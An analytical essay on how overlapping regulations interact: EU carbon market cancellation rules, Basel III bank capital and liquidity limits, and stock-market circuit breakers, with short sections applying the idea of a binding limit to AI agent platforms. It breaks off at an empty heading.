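Perino and colleagues call a policy complementary if it cuts total emissions by more than it cuts local emissions, as with German renewable support in 2020. This is a weaker test than the one for reinforcing instruments, which compares a pair with what each would do alone. Without a carbon market, W would be 0 and, all else equal, German support would cut total emissions by 150 tons for every 100 tons cut in Germany, instead of 119. So the subsidy and the carbon market overlap even in the best case in the table. Whenever W is between 0 and 1, a policy that cuts emissions on its own cuts them by less inside the carbon market.

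A rule can also have no effect because another one is stricter. The Dutch price floor for electricity started at €14.90 a ton in 2022 and was due to rise to €31.90 by 2030. In June 2022 the EU permit price was already above the floor, so the floor had no effect. The 12% in the table applies only if the floor is higher than the permit price.

### Why dates matter

W is below 1 in the EU because of the Market Stability Reserve, a mechanism that removes surplus permits. Companies can save unused permits for later years. Under the rules that Perino and colleagues analysed, if companies hold more than 833 million saved permits at the end of a year, the EU moves a number of permits equal to a percentage of that total from later auctions into the reserve. If the reserve grows beyond a certain size, the EU cancels the excess.

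Suppose a country saves one ton in 2025 and so leaves one more permit unused. At the 12% rate in those rules, the reserve takes 12% of that permit in the first year, 12% of the remainder in the second, and so on. If this goes on until 2030, 0.88⁵ = 0.53 of the permit is left for someone to use, which is where the W of 0.53 comes from. For a ton saved in 2020, the reserve has longer to work and starts at a rate of 24%, so Perino and colleagues use 0.21. (Their formula as printed gives 0.18, which would make little difference to the table.)

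Once companies' savings drop below 833 million permits, the reserve stops taking in more. W then returns to 1, and further local cuts don't reduce total emissions. Perino and colleagues assume this happens in 2030, but the estimates they cite range from 2022 to 2048. An unchanged policy could therefore lose its benefit a few years after it begins.

Announcing a policy long in advance can even raise emissions, as a simplified version of Perino and colleagues' two-period model shows. Suppose the EU cancels half of the extra permits that companies save in the first period, and that 40% of companies' response to a lower permit price comes in that period.

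- A rule that takes effect at once cuts permit demand by 100 tons in the first period. The lower price brings back 25 of these tons, so companies save 75 more permits. The EU cancels half of those, and total emissions fall by 37.5 tons.
- A government announces a rule that will cut demand by 100 tons in the second period. Companies expect permits to be plentiful later, so the price falls now. They emit 50 tons more in the first period and save 50 fewer permits, which means that the EU cancels 25 fewer. Total emissions rise by 25 tons.

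In the second case, W is 1.25. The two rules are equally strict and apply in the same place, but one cuts emissions and the other raises them.

Germany's law to end coal power by 2038 combines early and late cuts. When Perino and colleagues allowed for announcement effects and assumed that the reserve stays active until 2048, W remained below 0.5 until the mid-2030s and rose above 1 for cuts in or after 2048. If a government instead amends a coal phase-out so that old plants close sooner but new, efficient ones may run longer, permit demand falls early and rises later. In this unusual case, W can be negative, which means that the carbon market and the added rule reinforce each other and total emissions fall by more than permit demand does.

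The EU has changed the reserve's rules since these calculations. Originally, it cancelled permits in the reserve above the number auctioned the previous year. Since 2024 the limit has been fixed at 400 million, and the EU has cancelled 3.2 billion permits in total, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026). In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits so that the reserve would have more to release when permits become scarce after the mid-2030s.

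In October, governments and the Parliament agreed to keep cancellation but raise the limit to 700 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The limit stays at 400 million until the new decision enters into force.

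The difference between the proposal and the compromise matters for every national climate policy in the EU. Without cancellation, a permit that a country's extra effort pushed into the reserve could be released in the 2030s or 2040s, so the effort would mostly delay emissions. Under the compromise, the EU still cancels the permit if the reserve already holds more than 700 million, but otherwise the permit stays available. A W of 0.21 was therefore right, at best, for one year under one set of rules. The European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026) describes a wider proposal that would change the reserve again.

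### State car standards inside a federal average

The waterbed effect can arise even without a permit market, wherever a rule limits a total or an average and lets companies decide how to meet it. Perino and colleagues cite earlier research on state and federal rules in the United States, including a 2012 study by Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem on state limits on car emissions nested inside a federal standard.

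A federal standard of this kind applies to the average of all the cars a manufacturer sells nationwide. Suppose the federal limit is an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and a manufacturer that sells 100 cars just meets it. If the states where it sells 40 of those cars then require an average of 220 grams, the manufacturer can comply with both rules by letting the other 60 cars rise to an average of 270 grams, since 40 × 220 + 60 × 270 = 25,000, the same total as before. Drivers in the strict states get cleaner cars, but total emissions from the country's new cars stay the same, assuming people drive the same distances.

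How much of the state's cut remains depends on whether the federal standard is binding. If the manufacturer was already at 235 grams because fuel was expensive, it had no reason to use the slack, and the state limit could cut the national total. The offset is also incomplete if selling one clean model everywhere is cheaper than building a dirtier version for the other states. If only half of the slack goes to dirtier cars, half of the state's cut remains.

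The direct remedy is to tighten the outer limit by as much as the inner rule saves. In the example, lowering the federal average to 238 grams would keep the other 60 cars at 250 and preserve the whole cut. In a carbon market, the equivalent is to cancel one permit for every ton the extra rule saves. Both require cooperation from the government that sets the outer limit, which may not be the one that wanted the extra rule.

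### When several instruments are worth having

If a cap is already in place, a second rule seems hard to justify on emissions alone, but governments usually have other goals too. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's rule of thumb is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. The same logic applies in algebra, where two equations with only one unknown usually have no solution.

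A carbon price can be high enough to meet an emissions target and still produce too little research into clean technology, because the company that pays for an invention can't keep competitors from learning from it. Raising the price further would encourage more research but cut emissions by more than the target requires. A research subsidy addresses the research shortfall directly. Under a fixed cap, the subsidy might not reduce this year's emissions at all, yet it could be well worth the money. Perino and colleagues leave such benefits out of their calculations, along with local economic development and the distribution of costs, so a surviving share of zero doesn't measure a policy's overall value.

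Even with a single target, one instrument may not overcome every obstacle. Bennear and Stavins argued in 2007 that several instruments can be justified when there are several market failures at once, meaning situations in which people acting in their own interest produce a bad result overall. In a rented flat, for example, the landlord chooses the boiler but the tenant pays for the gas. A carbon price raises the tenant's bill but gives the landlord little reason to buy a better boiler, whereas a building code applies to the landlord directly. The code would be less useful if the owner lived there and paid the bill.

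Tinbergen's rule therefore doesn't justify adding instruments freely. A second instrument is justified only if there is a second target or an obstacle that the first instrument can't remove. Otherwise, it is simpler to set the first instrument at the right level.

### Sixty-nine large drops in emissions

The broadest evidence in favour of mixing policies comes from *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, August 2024). The study used a database of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. It started with changes in emissions, whereas most evaluations pick a policy and estimate its effect. An algorithm searched each country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport for sudden drops that a comparison group of countries did not share, after allowing for economic growth, population,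 weather and the country's own trend.

Stechemesser and colleagues found 69 large drops in emissions, averaging 19%. They then looked for policy changes within two years of each drop and found at least one for 63 of them. Of these 63, 70% coincided with two or more policies.

Most types of policy also had larger effects in a mix than alone. In the buildings sector, emissions drops that coincided with a ban or phase-out averaged about 32% when other policies accompanied it and about 13% when it was the only one. Labels and cuts in fossil fuel subsidies appeared only in mixes. Taxation, which includes carbon taxes, fuel taxes and emissions trading, was the exception. It did about as well alone as in a mix, or better, in all four sectors.

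A serious objection is that the study starts from successes. If a mix of policies achieved nothing, the algorithm finds no drop in emissions, so the mix is left out of the comparison. The 70% figure is the share of successes that were mixes, not the share of mixes that succeeded. If governments usually adopt policies in mixes, most successes will involve mixes even if combining policies doesn't help.

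A rough calculation suggests that much of the match could be coincidence. About 1,500 policy changes over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years average 0.37 a year for each sector in each country. The five calendar years from two years before a drop to two years after it would therefore contain 1.8 changes on average. If the changes fell at random, about 84% of such windows would contain at least one, and about 65% of those would contain two or more. The study's figures are 91% and 70%. Real policy changes come in clusters, so the chance figures could easily be off by ten points or more. Still, the timing alone is weak evidence that the policies caused the drops, and even weaker evidence for policy mixes.

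The difference in size doesn't show that the policies in a mix strengthened each other. If a ban that cuts emissions by 13% and a separate policy that cuts them by 22% worked independently, together they would leave 0.87 × 0.78 = 0.68 of emissions, a 32% cut. That is also the average cut for mixes that include a ban, so two independent policies could produce the same result. The algorithm also can't detect drops smaller than 4.5% to 13%, depending on the case. It would miss three policies that each cut emissions by 4% if they were introduced separately, but might detect their combined effect.

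Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge that one strong policy may account for a mix's whole effect, or that one of the policies may even weaken the others. They also warn against using the averages to predict what a given mix would achieve in another country. Their results for developing countries rest on very few cases, and they found no successful mixes in those countries' electricity sectors.

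Stechemesser and colleagues look for drops in one country's emissions, while Perino and colleagues want to know what happens to total emissions. One of the main examples in the Stechemesser study is British electricity, where emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016 after the government set a minimum carbon price in 2013. The government had also announced the end of coal power, tightened air pollution standards and supported renewable energy. But Britain was then part of the EU carbon market, which had a fixed cap until the 2018 reform, so the permits that British power stations no longer needed were available to companies elsewhere in Europe. The policy mix may therefore have reduced total emissions much less than it reduced Britain's.

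Displacement could distort the comparison. If one country's rule moves production to a neighbour in the comparison group, the neighbour's higher emissions make the first country's drop look larger than it was. This is probably a small problem for British electricity, since Perino and colleagues expect that limited cable capacity kept displacement to the continent low. It could matter more for small countries with well-connected grids.

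The results by sector are easier to trust as a rough guide because they fit the argument about obstacles. In industry, where profit-seeking companies pay for energy and choose the equipment, pricing alone accounted for 43% of successes in developed economies. In transport, 94% of the emissions drops that coincided with any policy coincided with a mix of policies. Car buyers may give little thought to fuel costs years ahead, so a price alone leaves part of the problem unsolved.

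### Agents under a quota, and agents that can leave

A platform for AI agents can easily create its own waterbed effect. Suppose it caps automated tasks at 1,000 an hour and agents are always waiting for a free slot. The platform then taxes a harmful type of task, and agents give up 200 of these tasks an hour, each of which did 1 unit of harm. Other agents take the 200 slots, so the total stays at 1,000 tasks an hour.

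The comparison with carbon is inexact because a displaced ton is as harmful as the original, while a replacement task can be more or less harmful than the one it replaces. If the new tasks each do 0.3 units of harm, total harm falls by 140 units instead of 200. If the waiting agents mostly want to run more harmful tasks, at 1.5 units each, total harm rises by 100. A tax aimed precisely at harm should usually reduce it somewhat even under a quota, whereas a flat transaction tax may only change whose tasks get through. A platform that wants the full 200-unit reduction can retire the empty slots, as the EU cancels permits, but it then loses whatever useful work would have filled them.

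This applies only if the quota is binding. If a platform allows 1,000 tasks an hour and receives 600, nobody is waiting for the capacity the tax frees. It is therefore worth checking which rule is binding before adding another.

Agents may also switch to another platform. In the formula for L, displacement grows with the other producers' ability to expand, and a software platform can often expand by renting more servers. If it could expand almost without limit, the term m / (m + D/S) would approach 1, and nearly all the lost activity would reappear elsewhere. The rule would then raise total harm if the other platform did even slightly more harm per task. That is an extreme case, and the formula assumes that the two sides sell the same thing in a competitive market. A reputation score that an agent can't take along would make leaving harder, while the common protocols that AI companies are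 developing would make it easier. Nobody has measured L for AI agents.

The distinction between kinds of rules probably carries over to AI agents better than any number does. A cap on an agent's activity gives its owner little choice but to do less or leave the platform. A charge based on expected harm also lets the owner respond by making the agent more careful, so it should drive away less business for the same reduction in harm. Measures that reduce demand for a harmful activity could also help on platforms that never adopted them. For example, if website owners offered a free bulk download of their data, agents on every platform would have less reason to overload those sites with requests.

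A platform that looks only at its own records would miss most of this. After it introduces a strict audit, harmful deals on the platform might fall by 100 while 85 appear on a competitor's, as with the Dutch price floor. The platform would record a reduction of 100 when the net reduction was 15.

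## What happens when several bank safety rules apply at once?

Banks are fragile because they make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agreed on a package of rules called Basel III. Its core is two rules on capital and two on liquidity. Regulators developed the capital rules separately from the liquidity rules (Casellina, Castrén and colleagues, *Simplifying Basel III*, 2026). They are now debating whether they can simplify the system without making banks less safe. The answer depends largely on which rule is binding for each bank.

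### Four limits on one balance sheet

A bank pays for its loans and securities with debt, such as deposits and bonds, and with equity, the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. The four rules limit how it can combine them:

- The leverage rule requires equity of at least a fixed share of all assets, however safe they are. The international minimum is 3%.
- The risk-weighted rule also requires a minimum of equity but counts each asset according to its risk. A government bond may count for nothing and a business loan for its full value.
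- The 30-day rule (officially the liquidity coverage ratio) requires enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals expected in a month of severe stress.
- The one-year rule (the net stable funding ratio) requires enough funding that is likely to stay for a year to support the bank's long-term assets.

Casellina and colleagues describe a bank using just two numbers, the share of its assets that are risky (φ) and the share of its funding that is debt (β). Each rule sets a ceiling on β.

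| Rule | Ceiling on debt | What the other symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | β ≤ 1 − L | L: required equity as a share of all assets |
| Risk-weighted | β ≤ 1 − Rμφ | R: required equity as a share of risk-weighted assets; μ: average weight of risky assets |
| 30-day | β ≤ (1 − φ)ω/α | ω: share of safe assets that count as liquid; α: share of debt withdrawn in a month of stress (the run-off rate) |
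| One-year | β ≤ (1 − ηφ)/(1 − δ) | η: share of risky assets that need stable funding; δ: share of debt that counts as stable |

Only the lowest ceiling constrains the bank, and it comes from whichever rule requires the most equity. In Casellina and colleagues' example, L is 3%, R is 12% and μ is 0.5, so the risk-weighted rule requires equity of 0.12 × 0.5 × φ, or 6% of φ, the risky share of assets. The two rules require the same 3% when half the assets are risky. If 30% are risky, the risk-weighted rule requires only 1.8%, so the leverage rule binds. If 80% are risky, the risk-weighted rule requires 4.8% and binds instead.

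At most one capital rule can bind at a time, except where two ceilings cross. In practice, the same is true of the liquidity rules. But a capital rule and a liquidity rule can easily bind at the same time. If α is 0.15 and all safe assets count as liquid, the bank in the example can raise its risky assets to about 86% of the total, with about 5.1% equity. At that point it reaches both the risk-weighted capital limit and the 30-day liquidity limit.

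Casellina and colleagues call capital and liquidity rules substitutes, because regulators can make banks safer by tightening either, but add that the two discourage different kinds of business. In the example, raising R from 12% to 18% would increase the equity of a bank at that corner to 7.8% but leave its share of risky assets at 86%. Raising α from 0.15 to 0.25 would cut its risky assets to 76% but also lower its equity to 4.6%. Regulators who worry about loan losses would therefore choose differently from those who worry about bank runs.

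### Which limit is nearest for 87 European banks

Casellina and colleagues applied the framework to 87 large banks that held over 92% of the EU banking system's assets, using data from the end of 2024. If these banks took on more debt, 71 would reach the risk-weighted limit before the leverage limit. If they instead bought more risky assets, 72 would reach the 30-day limit first, nine the one-year limit (the paper gives ten elsewhere) and six the risk-weighted limit. Most banks keep well above the minimums, so the "binding" limit here is the one a bank would reach first.

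For each bank closest to the one-year limit, a higher run-off rate would make the 30-day rule equally strict. The calculated increase for the median bank is about a quarter, for example from 0.15 to 0.19. The most affected bank's rate would rise from about 0.10 to 0.16. A moderate tightening of the 30-day rule would therefore make the one-year rule redundant for every bank in the sample.

The 30-day rule gives debt that falls due in six months a run-off rate of zero, whereas the one-year rule counts only part of that debt as stable. One way to bring the two rules closer together is to give such debt a positive run-off rate under the 30-day rule.

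The calculation holds each bank's balance sheet fixed, though. Banks change their assets and funding when the rules change, as Casellina and colleagues acknowledge, so a rule that is redundant today might not stay redundant after regulators abolish it.

Which limit a bank hits first also depends on what goes wrong. When Casellina and colleagues simulated loan losses alone, 17 banks hit the leverage limit before the risk-weighted one. When depositors also withdrew money, 12 of those 17 hit the risk-weighted limit first. A bank that pays depositors out of its safe assets shrinks, so its equity becomes a larger share of its remaining assets and the leverage rule is easier to meet.

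A map of the four rules can also leave out the limit that a bank responds to. In the Bank of England's 2025 stress test, Barclays' capital ratio would have fallen to 8.8%, against a minimum of 7.2%, but its planned countermeasures would have kept the ratio at 9.3%. Casellina and colleagues consider 9.3% the better guide to how much room Barclays needs. EU banks must also hold enough equity and bonds to absorb losses if they fail, and some may be closer to that requirement than to any of the four in the map.

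### Are the two liquidity rules redundant or complementary?

Behn, Corrias and Rola-Janicka (2019), in *On the interaction between different bank liquidity requirements*, studied 224 euro-area banks and concluded that the 30-day rule on liquid assets and the one-year rule on stable funding are both needed. At the end of 2017, about a third of the banks had a smaller surplus of stable funding than of liquid assets, and several met the 30-day rule but not the one-year rule, which was not yet in force. The one-year rule tended to be tighter for banks that do little lending and for lenders that rely on wholesale markets instead of ordinary depositors.

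A balance sheet from their article shows that the two ratios need not move together. A bank has 10 units of liquid assets to cover 5 units of debt that lenders might suddenly withdraw, and 85 units of stable funding to cover 75 units of illiquid assets. Its 30-day ratio is 200% and its one-year ratio is 113%. If it swaps 5 units of liquid assets for assets that count toward neither ratio, the 30-day ratio drops to 100% and the one-year ratio stays the same.

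The example also shows that which rule is tighter depends on how tightness is measured. Before the swap, the bank has a surplus of 5 units under the 30-day rule and 10 under the one-year rule, so the 30-day limit is nearer. Measured as a ratio, however, the one-year rule is tighter, because its 113% is much closer to the minimum than the 30-day rule's 200%. Behn and colleagues see no definite answer about which measure is better.

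The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Behn and colleagues and Casellina and colleagues both find that each rule, at its present setting, limits some banks. The newer paper adds that a stricter 30-day rule could do the work of both. A rule that is redundant for most banks can still add protection across the system by restraining the few that the other rule doesn't limit.

The 30-day rule may also encourage the kind of funding that the one-year rule requires. Aldasoro, Doerr and Zhou (2026), in *Liquidity regulation and bank funding costs*, found that wholesale funding costs fell more steeply for banks with greater exposure to the 30-day rule, and that these banks moved from short-term to longer-term debt. This gives some support for having a single rule, although debt can fall outside the 30-day rule and still come due within a year.

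Clerc, Lecarpentier and Pouvelle (2025), in *Basel III joint regulatory constraints*, looked for interactions directly, using data on 54 French banks from 2014 to 2023. They measured effects on lending growth, so their results provide little evidence about safety. Across all banks and periods, only one of six pairs of ratios had a significant interaction, which was small. Among weaker banks during market stress, the leverage ratio interacted with both liquidity ratios. Clerc and colleagues call these ratios partial substitutes, meaning that their combined effect on lending was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The estimates are not very stable, since the interaction between the leverage ratio and the one-year ratio was positive for all banks under stress but negative for the weaker ones.

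Clerc and colleagues also judged that the leverage rule was closer to binding than the risk-weighted rule for their banks, the reverse of the result for most of the 87 European banks. Part of the difference may come from what each study counts as the requirement. With a 3% leverage rule, the two rules require the same amount of capital when the average risk weight across all assets equals 3% divided by R, the risk-weighted requirement. The average risk weight in the French sample was 38%.

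| Risk-weighted requirement (R) | Average risk weight at which the binding rule switches | Binding rule for a bank at 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Basel minimum) | 50% | Leverage |
| 8.5% (with the standard extra buffer) | 35% | Risk-weighted |
| 12% (Casellina and colleagues' example) | 25% | Risk-weighted |

The same bank can therefore be classified either way, depending on whether the analyst includes the buffers that regulators add to the minimum.

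### An idle rule as a backstop

A rule that is slack today may still be valuable if the binding rule relies on estimates that could be wrong. Of the 87 European banks, 55 use their own models to estimate risk weights, with supervisors' approval. Gambacorta and Karmakar (2018), in *Leverage and Risk-Weighted Capital Requirements*, explain how the leverage rule guards against errors in such models with an identity:

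equity / total assets = (equity / risk-weighted assets) × (risk-weighted assets / total assets).

If a model understates risk, the first ratio on the right rises and the second falls. The bank looks better capitalised under the risk-weighted rule, but its leverage ratio, on the left, doesn't change.

In the model economy, 60% of lending goes to households, with a risk weight of 37%, and 40% goes to companies, with a weight of 92%. The average weight is 59%, so an 8.5% risk-weighted rule requires about €5 of equity for every €100 of loans. If optimism during a boom halved the weights while the true risk stayed the same, the rule would require only €2.50. Adding a 5% leverage rule would keep the requirement at €5, but a 3% rule would raise it only to €3, so a backstop set far below the normal requirement protects only against large errors.

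Gambacorta and Karmakar used 5% in their simulations because it fits their simplified economy, which has no government bonds. They don't recommend it for real banks. The leverage rule was tight in booms and loose in downturns, and its benefits appeared to be substantially higher than its costs. However, banks never fail in the model, so it measures the rule's effects on the level and stability of the economy but leaves out what may be the main benefit, fewer financial crises.

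In the European data, the 17 banks that hit the leverage limit first after loan losses show the pattern that the backstop is meant to catch. They had more equity than the other 70 relative to risk-weighted assets (21% against 18%) but less relative to a measure of total exposure (5.3% against 6.9%). Many are specialised lenders, such as mortgage banks and cooperatives, so their low risk weights may be accurate. But if the weights are too low, these banks have less equity for their size than the others to absorb losses.

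Clerc and colleagues cite more direct evidence on safety from a 2023 study by Buckmann and others. It found that the leverage, risk-weighted and one-year ratios together correctly identified a high proportion of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis or the European debt crisis. That supports using several ratios as warning signs, but it doesn't show how banks would have behaved if all three had been binding requirements.

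### What happens when the backstop binds

A leverage rule is designed to ignore how risky each asset is. If a bank replaces €10 of government bonds with €10 of business loans, its total assets stay the same, so the leverage rule requires no extra equity. The risk-weighted rule in the earlier example requires another 60 cents of equity for the same swap. When the leverage rule is the binding one, a bank therefore has a reason to take more risk and to avoid safe, low-return business.

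US regulators gave this reason for relaxing the leverage rule for the largest American banks in 2025. Before the change, a parent company needed equity of more than 5% of its total exposure to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and its insured bank subsidiaries needed 6% to count as well capitalised. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* lowers the requirement for parents to 3% plus half of a surcharge based on their importance to the financial system. It uses the same formula for subsidiaries but caps the addition at 1%, so they need at most 4%. The change took effect on 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt it from January.

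The regulators were especially concerned about the market for US government bonds. In March 2020, trading conditions there deteriorated rapidly and dealers were reluctant to buy more bonds. The Federal Reserve responded by temporarily leaving these bonds out of the leverage calculation for parent companies. The 2025 change was meant to reduce the need for such exemptions by making the leverage rule a backstop "rather than a frequently binding constraint".

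Critics replied that banks would use the freed capital for riskier business or pay it out to shareholders. Some argued that risk weights understate the danger of government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. One commenter argued that a leverage rule must sometimes bind to be effective, and another proposed raising the risk-weighted requirement instead of lowering the leverage requirement.

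The last proposal matters because either lowering a binding leverage rule or raising R can turn the rule into a backstop. With R at 12% and μ at 0.5, a 6% leverage rule binds for every mix of assets. Lowering the rule to 4% makes it bind only for banks with less than two-thirds of their assets in the risky category. Keeping it at 6% and raising R to 18% gives the same two-thirds cutoff. But a bank with half its assets in the risky category would need 4% equity after the first change and 6% after the second. Wanting a backstop therefore doesn't, on its own, justify relaxing the leverage rule.

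Using the two capital rules together also limits the damage that each would do alone. In the example with a 3% leverage rule, a bank with 30% risky assets could raise that share to 50% without adding equity. Above 50%, the risk-weighted rule would require more equity. That would limit the incentive to take risks but not remove it, although Banque de France (2025) writes that applying the rules together "eliminates their counterproductive effects".

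### Risk that moves to exempt banks

A rule can shift risk to banks it doesn't cover, which can undo part of its benefit, so a map of binding rules needs to include those banks too. In *Liquidity regulation and banks*, Sundaresan and Xiao (2024) studied the US 30-day rule when it applied to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The average liquidity ratio of covered banks rose from around 95% before the rule to around 120% by the end of 2017. Over the same period, the ratios of smaller, exempt banks got worse, especially where they competed with more covered banks.

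Sundaresan and Xiao argue that covered banks bought more liquid assets, which made liquidity more expensive and made it more profitable for exempt banks to fund illiquid loans with short-term debt. This only partly offset the covered banks' gain in liquidity. Covered banks held about 80% of the sector's assets, so the sector still became more liquid overall. Exempt banks remained more liquid on average than covered ones, although they are smaller and find it harder to raise money in a crisis.

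In a model that Sundaresan and Xiao calibrated to US data, the 30-day rule closed about half of the gap in welfare between an unregulated banking system and the best possible one. A stricter version did no better, because it displaced more risk and crowded out more lending. Letting banks pay the central bank a fee for a guaranteed credit line, which they could count towards the liquidity requirement, closed up to 70% of the gap. The fee works like an externality tax on fragile funding but doesn't force banks to fill their balance sheets with liquid assets. The result is simulated, but it illustrates how two different instruments can work better together than a stricter version of one.

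### Finding the binding limit for AI agents

Before adding or removing an instrument, a platform for AI agents should find out which instrument constrains which agents. If a platform has a crude limit of 1,000 transactions an hour per agent and a refined limit of 50 units of estimated harm an hour, agents that average less than 0.05 units of harm per transaction will reach the transaction limit first, and those that average more will reach the harm limit first.

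| Agent | Estimated harm per transaction | Transactions that the harm limit allows | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price checker | 0.01 | 5,000 | 1,000 transactions |
| Trader | 0.10 | 500 | 50 units of harm |

Removing the transaction limit would let the price checker do five times as much but would change nothing for the trader, as long as the harm estimates are right. If the scoring model mistakenly rated the trader's deals at 0.01 each, the harm limit would allow 5,000 of them, causing 500 units of harm. The transaction limit would keep the harm to 100 units, which is still twice the intended maximum.

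A second harm limit of 80 units, based on the same score, would be useless because any agent that meets the 50-unit limit also meets the 80-unit one, however wrong the score is. An 80-unit limit based on complaints from the agents' trading partners could catch cases that the score missed. A platform can check whether an inactive rule is a useful backstop by asking whether any realistic error, emergency or new type of agent would make it bind.

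The transaction limit has the same drawback as a binding leverage rule. The price checker's owner can't run more transactions but can make each one more profitable, and can raise the harm per transaction from 0.01 to 0.05 before reaching the harm limit. Total harm would then rise from 10 units an hour to 50. To make the transaction limit only a backstop, the platform could raise that limit for agents with a long record of harmless activity or tighten the harm limit. As with the American banks, these choices have very different effects on safety.

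The banking framework carries over best to limits, such as transaction caps, minimum reputation scores and circuit breaker thresholds. Taxes and expected fines work differently because they change the profit from every transaction they cover, even when an agent is far from every limit. They can also stop a limit from binding. If a tax leads the trader to make only 400 deals an hour, those deals cause an estimated 40 units of harm and neither limit binds. Removing the harm limit would then have no visible effect until the tax fell or trading became more profitable.

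## When do circuit breakers calm a market, and when do they spread the trouble?

Crossing a circuit breaker's threshold stops activity altogether, so anyone who expects that to happen has a reason to act first. A bank, by contrast, can stay just inside a capital limit for years and keep lending. Most of the evidence on whether this incentive to act early matters comes from stock exchanges, where circuit breakers have often worked as intended but have sometimes disrupted each other.

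### What a halt is meant to do

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell by more than 20% in one day in October 1987. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day.

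A pause in trading gives investors time to find out why prices are falling. *Critical Market Crashes* presents the argument that brokers can use the pause to contact clients for new instructions or more collateral, along with the objection that halts trap people who need to sell. A pause also gives buyers time to arrive. During a wave of selling, a market can run out of buyers even though many others would buy at the lower price if they knew about it.

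Halts can also limit the damage from mistakes, such as an order to sell far more shares than the trader intended. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated such mistakes in an artificial market. It compared a circuit breaker with a price limit, which forbids trades outside a set price range but lets others continue. The two prevented price falls about equally well when they had the same range and time settings. An exchange that already has one of them may therefore gain little from adding the other, at least against errors. According to the paper, the results might differ when prices fall for other reasons.

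The threshold is hard to choose. The first American rule set it in Dow points, so it became stricter in percentage terms as the index rose. On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 4.5% triggered a halt. Regulators then raised the first threshold to 10%, and in the "flash crash" of May 2010 the Dow fell 9.2% without a halt. IEX (2020), a stock exchange, recalls a consensus that a halt would have been better that day, and regulators later lowered the thresholds.

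### The rush before a halt

The magnet effect is the tendency of a price to move faster towards a halt because traders want to act before trading stops. Suppose an investor plans to sell some shares today. Selling at once costs 0.2% more than selling patiently, while getting trapped by a halt would cost 2% on average. The investor should hurry if the chance of a halt is above 0.2/2, or 10%. Hurried selling pushes the price down, which raises the chance of a halt and leads more investors to hurry. If getting trapped cost only 0.2%, the investor would have no reason to hurry unless a halt was certain.

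China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. After steep market falls in 2015, the securities regulator introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. The rule added a second layer to the existing 10% daily limit on price moves in individual shares.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the market hit both thresholds. It hit both again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted half an hour. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, saying the rule had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

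The table compares these two days with the American halts. The percentages for 1997 are conversions from points.

| Date | First threshold | Second threshold | Time from reopening to second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 1 minute (as DW reported) |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Not reached |

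The gap between the thresholds may matter as much as their level. When Chinese trading resumed at about 5% down, a further fall of two points would leave investors unable to trade until the next day. The short halt was in effect a warning that a long one was close. The American rules of 1997 had a similar gap and a similar result. In 2020 the American gap was six points, so the second threshold was still far away when trading resumed. This evidence covers only a handful of days, though, and falls of 13% are rare under any rule.

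Prices in China may also have fallen for other reasons. A six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire, and BOFIT mentions a weak business survey. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth, and contributed to volatility. But we can't tell from two days of trading how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

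### Why a halt can lower prices before it happens

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) worked out a mechanism for the magnet effect in a draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, which is safe only as long as they can sell quickly if the price drops. They can't sell once the market closes, so they have to repay their debt before then. They do this by selling shares to the pessimists, and the price falls to what the pessimists think the shares are worth.

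As a simplified example, suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90, and the usual price is an average weighted by each group's wealth. If optimists hold 80% of the wealth, the price is $98. When trading halts, the price has to drop $8 to $90, even though nothing about the company has changed. If optimists held only 40% of the wealth, the price would start at $94 and drop by $4. The drop is therefore larger when pessimists hold less of the wealth, a result that Chen and colleagues call surprising.

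Investors foresee this, so prices are lower and more volatile even before the threshold is near. The halt makes very large daily price ranges less likely, which is part of what its designers want, but it makes moderately large ranges more common. The draft model assumes a market with no panics, errors or missing information, so a halt has no problem to solve. The model can therefore show a halt's drawbacks, but not whether its benefits outweigh them.

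The model implies that old data are a poor guide to how often a new threshold will be hit. BOFIT reports that China's rule would have halted trading 20 times if it had been in force in the summer of 2015. That count was already a sign that the 5% threshold was too tight, and the true number would probably have been higher, because no one in 2015 was rushing to trade before a halt.

In the published version of their paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found support for the model in S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest halt. As that distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely, with volatility rising faster close to the threshold. This fits a magnet effect, but a market gets close to a 7% fall only on very bad days, when trading would be heavy and volatile anyway.

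### Evidence that halts help

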